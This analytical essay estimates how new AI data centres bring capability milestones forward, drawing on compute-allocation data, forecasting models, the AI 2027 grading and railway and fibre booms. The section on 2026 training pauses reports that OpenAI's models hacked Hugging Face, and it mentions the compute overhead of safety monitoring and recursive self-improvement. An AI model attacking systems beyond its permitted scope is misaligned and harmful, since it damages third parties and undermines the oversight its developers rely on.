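If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its 2024 and 2025 rate, an unexpected data centre that doubled OpenAI's compute would bring later AI milestones forward by roughly three to six months. The estimate is three months if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and six if it does. Very few announced projects would double a developer's compute, and much of the world's new capacity never reaches the developers of the most capable models.

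None of this depends on why the buyer wanted the chips.

### Where new compute goes

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of this total between them, and OpenAI alone used 10–15%. The compute these five didn't use ran smaller developers' models, open models that anyone can download, and systems for images, biology or recommendations.

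Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, used slightly under half of the company's total. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought half of it was used to choose which posts and advertisements to show. A rise in Google's or Meta's capital spending therefore adds much less to frontier AI than a lease of the same size that Anthropic signs for its own use.

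A frontier developer also has to divide its compute between customers and research. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 51% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Total compute spending grew by $6.6 billion between those two periods, and about $4.7 billion of the increase, or 71%, went to these uses. Some of that paid for employees' everyday use of Claude, so 71% is an upper estimate of research's share of the increase.

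The split may have changed since then. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of 2026. That implies spending of about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.73, either because Anthropic gave more compute to research or because new capacity arrived before the customers to use it.

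Suppose 10 GW of new AI capacity comes online worldwide. If 45% goes to the five frontier developers, and they all use two-thirds of their compute for training and research, as Anthropic does, only 3 GW helps develop new frontier models.

Most of that 3 GW would go to experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. A better model doesn't always need a larger training run. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled that year.

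### Training pauses in 2026

Safety problems held back some training in 2026 at companies that had the chips for it. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted a larger run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

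The chips didn't necessarily stand idle during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Heath writes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. But OpenAI explained in August that many of the affected workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, so more chips would probably not have ended the pause sooner.

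The new safeguards also use some compute. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A cluster running only monitored inference would therefore do a sixth less work. For a company whose compute quadruples every year, that would equal losing about seven weeks of growth.

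### How forecasts turn compute into dates

The best-known compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* model from 2020. She estimated the compute needed to train an AI with human-level abilities from how much computing the human brain is thought to do. She then projected when developers would reach that amount as they spent more, chips got cheaper and algorithms became more efficient. Sarma and colleagues report that her median date for AGI was around 2050, and that later analyses with faster trends in compute and algorithms give a central estimate of around 2030.

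These forecasts usually combine compute and algorithms into "effective compute". If a developer doubles its number of chips and halves the compute its algorithms need for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

Most of the result depends on how much effective compute the target needs. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year. The last column shows what happens if compute only doubles each year and algorithms keep their pace:

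| Increase in effective compute needed | Years at fourfold compute growth | Years at twofold compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 million times | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 billion times | 7.9 | 10.6 |

At the faster rate, doubling today's compute moves the date by three months, while a thousandfold error in the target moves it by 2.6 years. An error that large is quite possible, because nobody knows whether the brain is a good guide to what an AI needs.

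Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI. Sarma and colleagues find that its results depend largely on how fast AI can replace human researchers. Under a wide range of assumptions, going from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can do all of it takes a few years instead of decades. A new data centre matters in this model partly because it can run more AI systems that do research.

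### If compute grows half as fast

Whitfill and colleagues extend a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rather than guess how much compute AGI would need. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

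They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need their own compute, E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much progress speeds up when experimental compute increases, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the growth rate of algorithms gets most of the way to this steady rate within months.

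The last step brings back the horizon. Let s be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, then

growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

The horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates, so s × (1 + λ/β) must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

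Suppose a target is six doublings away, such as going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take 64, and the horizon doubles every four months:

| Growth of compute | Months per doubling | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 4 | 24 months |
| Rises by a tenth | 3.6 | 22 months |
| Halves after one year | 4, then 8 | 36 months |
| Halves immediately | 8 | 48 months |

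A one-off addition of compute has a smaller effect than a lasting change in growth. If a company's compute quadruples every year and a new site permanently keeps it 10% above plan, the company stays about 25 days ahead of plan. Doubling its compute would put it six months ahead, and quadrupling it would put it a year ahead.

OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration. Adding the first 800 MW in Ohio to 12 GW would raise OpenAI's capacity by 7%. If compute were then growing a little over threefold a year, this would bring OpenAI's progress forward by under three weeks, or by about five months if all 8 GW could open at once. Both estimates are too high if OpenAI's plan already includes the site, and delays would reduce the gains further.

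In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. If OpenAI's research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their estimates imply that doubling both compute and staff would eventually lengthen the horizon by about 85%, compared with about 50% for doubling compute alone.

### The seven-year delay

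Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed the growth rate for 2029–2030 would continue after 2030.

In this forecast, AI first completes one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because models reach 80% reliability at a given task length after they reach 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth.

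They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times since. In this model, there is no delay if OpenAI's compute keeps growing at the old rate after 2028, so the announcements that could change a forecast most are those about capacity planned for 2029 and later, which developers are least likely to complete on time.

### Does the evidence support the model?

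If the model is right and the algorithms stay the same, the horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size, but their developers trained them in nearly the same way. The horizons for the Llama models came from METR's task suite, though they were measured less carefully than usual. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the rest from benchmark scores.

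A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained its largest Llama models on the same amount of text as the small ones, which wastes some of their compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to about 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and some of the flattening remains after the correction.

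If the flattening is real, each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, and slower compute growth delays AI capabilities more. In a version with diminishing returns, the ability to complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. The seven-year delay for one-month tasks would then be too short.

However, growth in the time horizon has sped up without a matching change in compute growth. In January 2026, METR put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier estimate of seven months. OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months in 2024 and 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues found that its research compute has grown at a roughly constant rate since 2018.

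Algorithms may have improved faster, or developers may have moved compute to kinds of training that lengthen the horizon more. Returns to compute may also be rising, in which case the projected delays are too long. All three explanations make it risky to assume that the old ratio between compute and progress will hold.

How much of the past progress came from compute is also uncertain. The estimated 3.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If frontier training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithms supplied about 45% of the growth in effective compute, but the interval allows for a share from 30% to 70%. Some of those gains may not carry over to future models, because a technique that helps a small model can do little for a much larger one.

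Compute would still be important even if algorithms accounted for a large share of AI progress, provided researchers need compute to discover them. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, more compute is ultimately responsible for all the progress. But if the best ideas come from people thinking and need only small experiments to check them, most of the algorithmic progress would have happened without the extra data centres.

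### Could AI improve itself without more chips?

Whitfill and colleagues exclude a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They assume that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, so even a million AI researchers would have to wait for compute. They accept that their model would no longer hold if such a singularity began.

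The case against this exclusion is that AI systems doing research could get far more out of the same chips. They could choose experiments better, test ideas on smaller models and stop failing runs sooner. Better algorithms would also let each chip run more of these systems, which could then find further improvements.

We can roughly gauge how strong this loop might be from Whitfill and colleagues' appendix, where they estimate λ/β at 0.95 and give researchers a weight of 0.67 in producing new ideas, with compute supplying the rest. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers per chip rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, a 1% improvement in efficiency produces 1% more researchers, who eventually produce another 0.64% improvement (0.67 × 0.95). The next round adds about 0.41%, and each later gain is smaller.

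Progress would accelerate without any new chips if each round of improvement produced more than the one before. That would require λ/β to be about 1.5, rather than the estimated 0.95. But if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need in the same proportion, each 1% improvement eventually leads to another 0.95%, and λ/β would need to be only slightly above 1. The estimates come from a single company, so they can't establish whether λ/β is above or below the threshold. The formula also assumes that researchers can substitute for compute fairly easily, and if they can't, the feedback loop is weaker.

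Anthropic is trying to create such a loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express. That removes a lot of human work, but writing code is only part of research, and people may still decide which experiments get the chips.

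If AI systems automate AI research but the resulting gains fade, new compute would become more valuable, because extra chips would run more automated researchers as well as more experiments. If progress can sustain itself, the compute that developers already have matters most, and a data center campus planned for 2030 might open after the decisive improvements.

### Why larger orders take longer

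Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because larger orders depend on slower parts of the supply chain. A developer can rent up to about $30 million of chips almost immediately. At around $30 billion, chipmakers have to upgrade existing plants, which takes about two years. At $300 billion, they have to build new plants, which takes four to five years.

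Investors pay for growth in stages, so a longer lead time also postpones the next stage. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and Epoch AI assumed this would grow 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the growing lead times would delay it until around 2035.

The five-year delay is less certain than the direction of the effect. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI gets five because the delays accumulate, though it explains this only briefly. When it discusses how it might be wrong, it also compares delays of four and eight months per tenfold increase, neither of which matches its main estimate of a year.

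Lead times could also shrink. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, whereas a project of that size typically takes about two years. A developer can also keep its largest training runs growing for a while by taking compute from other uses. Epoch AI thinks training compute could grow fivefold a year for another one or two years this way, although running fewer experiments might slow the search for better algorithms.

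OpenAI has since grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million.

The 2.2-fold rate is in dollars and the fourfold rate is in computing power. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the 2.2-fold rate corresponds to about 2.9-fold growth in computing power, which is still less than fourfold. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending kept tripling, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2029, without allowing for lead times.

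This doesn't refute the lead-time argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger share of the compute that the industry was building anyway. The two companies had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total, they will use about 80% of that total within five years.

After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require global AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Progress would continue even if spending levelled off, because companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the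 computing power they had.

A lease that moves existing chips to a frontier developer can therefore bring capabilities forward sooner than a much larger new campus. But this source of growth ends once the available chips have been moved, while new campuses and chip plants add to total computing capacity.

### Reading chip generations and opening dates

A forecaster can learn more from an announcement by converting it into the largest training run it would allow. The opening date suggests which generation of chips the site will use, and the chips and power together give its computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% of their rated speed perform about 10^24 operations, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. A site with a million H100-equivalents could perform about 10^27 in the same time, if one run could use the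 whole site.

Suppose a forecaster's trend called for a 5 GW site in 2028, but the largest one announced has only 2 GW. If the new chips do 2.5 times as much computing per watt as the forecaster assumed, the site's computing capacity is exactly on trend and the forecast shouldn't change.

New chip generations matter for their memory as well as their speed. A very large model has to be spread over many chips, and it runs cheaply only if those chips have enough combined memory and can exchange data quickly. A developer may be able to train such a model on its first few new machines but have to wait another year for enough of them to serve all its customers. In that case, the opening date of the first building is better evidence of when the capability will exist, and the completion date of the campus is better evidence of when people will widely use it.

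Reading announcements this way usually changes a forecast by a small amount. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032, if it hasn't already, because compute is growing fast. They expect growth to slow after 2032 and the yearly chance to fall to 5%. New announcements convince them that fast growth will last through 2033.

An extra year of rapid compute growth across the industry raises the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2033 from 49.5% to 52.2% and moves the median date from early 2034 to the summer of 2033. This effect is small, and a single campus could rarely justify a shift that large. The chances for 2027 and 2028 don't change, because compute in those years depends mostly on sites that companies have already started.

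Learning more about how transformative AI might arrive isn't necessarily a reason to forecast an earlier date either. Forecasters may learn that developers are using new sites to automate routine AI research, but their estimate of 10% a year may already include that possibility. They should raise the estimate only if automation is working better than they expected, or if developers have more compute for it than the forecast assumed.

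## Have past capacity announcements predicted when a technology would arrive?

Investors in earlier booms backed important technologies but misjudged when people would pay to use them. Britain eventually needed far more railway than it had in 1845, and the internet eventually needed far more fibre than it had in 1997, but investors expected that demand years too early. The AI record covers less than three years, during which capabilities have improved after every major announcement, including one that seemed to cut a plan by more than half.

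### OpenAI's plans beside AI progress

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion, mainly for chip factories. Nobody funded the plan, so it can't be tested as a forecast of compute. It is also an unclear sign of what Altman believed. A year earlier he had argued in an OpenAI essay that reaching AGI sooner could be safer, partly because there would be fewer spare chips to fuel a sudden jump in capability. A huge increase in chip production would weaken that argument. And if new plants take four to five years, as Epoch AI estimates, factories financed in 2024 would have produced few chips before 2028.

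The $7 trillion figure looks less absurd now than it did then. At the rate of spending they planned for 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would together spend that much in just under ten years.

OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, their $500 billion data-centre programme, at the White House in January 2025. Tangermann writes in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* that Altman told Donald Trump they needed his help "for AGI to get built here". OpenAI said it was committing $100 billion immediately, but Elon Musk disputed that the money existed.

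Stargate's chips came too late to explain the AI progress that followed its announcement. According to Epoch AI, the first Stargate site, in Abilene, had no working AI capacity in late June 2025 and about 130,000 H100-equivalents in late September. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, so Abilene can have contributed little to it. By December the site's capacity had grown to 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 15% of OpenAI's total. Seven other Stargate sites had no working capacity when Epoch AI last checked them, between November 2025 and April 2026. Abilene was never the largest AI data centre between September 2024 and May 2026, though less famous sites in Indiana and Atlanta were at times.

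The next table compares OpenAI's plans with two measures of progress across the field. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizons use a 50% success rate. The first three come from its January 2026 table, which predates a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Date | OpenAI's plan | Epoch AI's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
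| January 2025 | Stargate, $500 billion | 142 (o1, December 2024) | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February) |
| August 2025 | No major revision | 150 (GPT-5) | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion over eight years | – | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion through 2030 | – | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| August–September 2026 | 10 GW lease in Ohio | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | No reliable figure |

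If anything, the announcements followed progress. Epoch AI finds that its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, nine months before Stargate was announced. The $7 trillion reported two months before that acceleration can't have caused it, because nobody raised the money. Anthropic's largest compute orders also came after its revenue had jumped.

The February 2026 revision is the closest thing to a test, because OpenAI's planned total fell while the longest measured horizon more than doubled in three months. But much of the apparent cut came from the new total covering a shorter period. Tangermann obscures this by placing the whole $1.4 trillion before the end of the decade. The models of early 2026 also ran on compute that companies had ordered a year or more before. If OpenAI did cut its plan, the effect on capabilities would appear around 2028.

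OpenAI seems to have made the revision for financial reasons. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC that OpenAI had realised investors didn't like its "reckless approach to growth and spending". Other companies could also take over what it gave up. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion at Abilene, which may be the one OpenAI and Oracle dropped.

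Forecasters didn't predict earlier dates as planned spending rose, either. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", a lower bar than the site's main AGI question, moved later between late 2025 and mid-2026. In July 2026 it was August 2028, although the four big cloud companies had by then raised their capex plans for the year.

This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became more pessimistic. Suppose someone gives weakly general AI a 2% chance of arriving each month, provided it hasn't arrived already. Their median date is then always about 34 months away, so if eight months pass without it arriving, their median date moves eight months later even though their monthly estimate is still 2%. Forecasters may also have already expected the higher spending.

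This evidence is weak. If AI improves every quarter, it will improve after any announcement, whatever was announced. The plans in the table also all come from one company, and each revises or extends the last, so they amount to perhaps one or two independent observations. Testing whether announcements predict progress would require a period in which progress stalled, or many companies whose plans and results differed.

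### How the forecasts in *AI 2027* turned out

*AI 2027* allows a more careful comparison because it predicted compute and capabilities separately. In this April 2025 scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same authors, found that the measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace.

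| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | – | Mostly on pace |
| Largest training run | Much larger than before | Probably little larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion by June | $500 billion by October |
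| AI's boost to research on AI software | – | Behind |

The compute predictions were among the more accurate. AI Futures Project found that progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace when it averaged by category, and at 75% when it weighted all 15 predictions equally, because seven of them were about compute. It preferred the category average because it considered compute less central to tracking AI progress. Most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from not knowing what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce. Someone who knew in April 2025 exactly how much compute companies would add that year could still have expected capabilities to grow faster than they did.

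The largest training run, the measure most closely tied to big single sites, is the exception. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) quotes the scenario's figure of 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train the fictional leading company's public model, 50 times what GPT-4 needed. The graders guessed that no company had used much more compute than GPT-4.5 required, but they were very unsure because companies keep these figures secret.

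Some of the capability grades depend heavily on how progress is measured. The scenario predicted that the coding score would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%. It rose 2.5 points with Claude Opus 4.1, about a fifth of the predicted pace. But *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model a score of 80%, which would be about three-fifths of the predicted pace. The higher score probably allows the model several attempts. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as the scenario's central forecast, but only 0.66 times as fast as the scenario's published curve, which contained an error.

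The graders then stretched the scenario to fit the slower pace. The scenario allowed 21 months from April 2025 to the start of the takeoff at the beginning of 2027. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 32 months, so the takeoff starts in late 2027. The same adjustment moves its end to mid-2029. The graders also expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. Their timelines had already lengthened during 2025, while compute grew roughly as they had predicted.

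Other forecasters also overestimated capabilities. In a survey about 2025, they expected a score of 88% on the coding test by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much in response to the overshoot. Two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about timelines because they disagree about how well the tests measure general ability.

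### British railways in the 1840s

Parliament had to approve every new British railway, so historians know how much capacity promoters planned in each year of the boom called the Railway Mania. The authorised lengths below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), and the other two columns come from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Yearly revenue per mile |
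|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Parliament authorised about 9,800 miles of railway from 1844 to 1848. From 1843 to 1851 the network grew by about half that, or 4,850 miles. Odlyzko says that companies had built about 60% of almost 12,000 authorised miles by 1852, but his total appears to include the 2,000 miles already open before the boom.

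Britain eventually used a railway network as long as the promoters of the 1840s wanted, but they were wrong about the date. The lines approved by the end of the 1846 parliamentary session should have given the country about 10,000 miles of railway by 1850–1852. According to *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*, it had 10,433 miles in 1860, some of them on routes that promoters had proposed later. Many people in the 1840s expected at least 20,000 miles within a few years. Britain and Ireland together had almost 24,000 in 1920.

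Even in 1914, some of the track was unnecessary. Odlyzko (2016) cites the economist Mark Casson, who designed an alternative network and found that 13,000 miles could have done the work of the existing 20,000.

A delay of eight or ten years was enough to ruin the investment. Railway promoters typically promised that a mile of line would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year in revenue. They expected running costs to take 40% of that revenue, leaving a profit of £1,200, a return of 6%. In practice, construction cost about 50% more, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of it. A mile then cost £30,000 and made a profit of about £650 a year, a return of roughly 2%. Railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

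The promoters' demand forecasts were sometimes ridiculous. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* quotes a story about a man whom promoters sent to estimate traffic for a line in southern England in 1844. He counted the sheep in a Wiltshire town on the day of its fair and assumed that as many would travel every day of the year. He then doubled or trebled the number to allow for growth and calculated that the line could pay 15% from sheep alone.

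Railway companies kept building after they stopped believing the forecasts. Investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, because shareholders expected to earn a little from a finished line and nothing from an abandoned one. A company might likewise finish an AI campus because of the money it has already spent, even if it has lost confidence in its forecasts.

But the sceptics were no better at predicting when demand would arrive. In September 1843 *The Economist* wrote that most of England's great railway lines already existed, but within seven years the network had more than tripled.

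### Telecommunications fibre around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) shows that this was true only in 1995 and 1996. After that, traffic doubled about once a year. Traffic on American backbone networks grew from around 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to 20,000–35,000 at the end of 2000.

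Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error in the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The main American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months is 16-fold growth a year, so traffic would have reached about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, at least 7,000 times the real figure. Each American user would have had to download about 5 megabits every second, day and night.

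The claim spread because people repeated it without checking. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, traces one version, a doubling every 100 days, to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. The department attributed the estimate to UUNET, a large backbone company that sold internet capacity, based on a document from another company, Inktomi.

Companies then applied the internet's supposed growth to all long-distance traffic, most of which was still phone calls and private business lines. With the real growth rates at the end of 1997, total demand would rise about fourfold in four years:

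| Type of traffic | Share at the end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and similar data services | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand grew about fourfold in four years. Over the same period, companies laid enough cable to increase the length of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry up to 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, or 125 times as much as demand.

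Estimates of how much fibre was in use after the crash range widely, partly because they measure different things. A fibre is "lit" when equipment at its ends sends signals through it, but a lit fibre can have dozens of channels and use only a few. Channel Futures (2001) reports a count by the consultancy TeleChoice, which found that companies had lit 22% of the fibres on 22 American routes. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* gives an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that only 10% of the channels in working fibres were active. Together these would mean that about 2% of the channels were in use. The investment bank Merrill Lynch reached a similar figure of 3% in March 2001 and later 10.7% for 2002, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*

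In *Is Fiber Glut Real?*, TeleChoice and its largest telecommunications client, Williams Communications, denied that there was a general glut. They said that only three American routes had too much fibre and that more than 63% of routes were at or near capacity. Their denial and the claim of a glut can both be partly right, since a route may have plenty of unused fibre but no spare working equipment. Williams sold capacity, so it had an interest in denying a glut.

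Users also did not always fill new capacity quickly, although it was commonly believed that they would. When JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic link in May 1998, it announced that usage had been "brisk". In the following days traffic rose by less than a third, and on working days the link went from almost 60% full to about a third full.

In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years. That was too optimistic if they were counting all the unlit fibre, because demand that doubles every year takes seven years to close a 125-fold gap. About a decade after the crash, Communications of the ACM reported that much of the old capacity was still unlit, although American companies laid more new fibre in 2011 than in any year since 2000.

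The internet was as important as investors had hoped, but some of the fibre they paid for probably never carried any traffic. Better fibre came onto the market before anyone needed the old kind. Empty conduits, the pipes that hold the cable, stayed useful longer because companies could pull the newer fibre through them.

A company could also forecast demand correctly and still lose money. Global Crossing, which laid cables across the Atlantic, planned for traffic to double every year, and it did. But the company expected few competitors, and many entered the market because they believed traffic was growing much faster. Similarly, an AI company's compute order could reflect an accurate timeline even if the industry as a whole built far too much.

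### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Track and fibre were still useful when customers came late, but AI chips lose value too quickly to sit idle for long. If a chip loses a quarter of its value every year, it keeps about 13% after seven idle years and 6% after ten. A railway that opened in 1850 was still useful in 1860. The buildings and grid connections of an AI data centre will last longer than the chips, as conduits did, so only part of the investment depends on early demand. A chip order is therefore a more precise bet on the next few years than a railway was, and a mistake is much more expensive.

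More compute can also help create demand. AI developers use new chips for research and training, so overbuilding could bring better models, and customers for them, sooner. Extra fibre carried more web pages but did not make them better, and extra track did not improve the towns it connected nearly enough to fill the trains. Railway and fibre investors also had a technology that already worked and only had to guess how many people would pay for it, whereas someone who invests because they expect transformative AI has to guess when it will exist.

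So far, demand for AI also looks much stronger than demand for fibre did. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve in 2026, while American networks used only a few per cent of their capacity in 2001. AI revenue is easier to check than internet traffic was, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts. The leading AI company's 2025 revenue slightly exceeded even *AI 2027*'s prediction, and someone who graded the paper's predictions later wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead.

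People also remember the booms that ended badly. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a counterexample, an earlier British railway boom in the 1830s that was just as speculative but made money for its investors. It increased the network from about 200 miles in 1833 to 2,000 in 1843. At the end of 1841 a railway newspaper complained that almost any other use of the money would have been more profitable, but within about two years dividends had risen and investors wanted more lines. The investors' success persuaded people to ignore the warnings in 1845.
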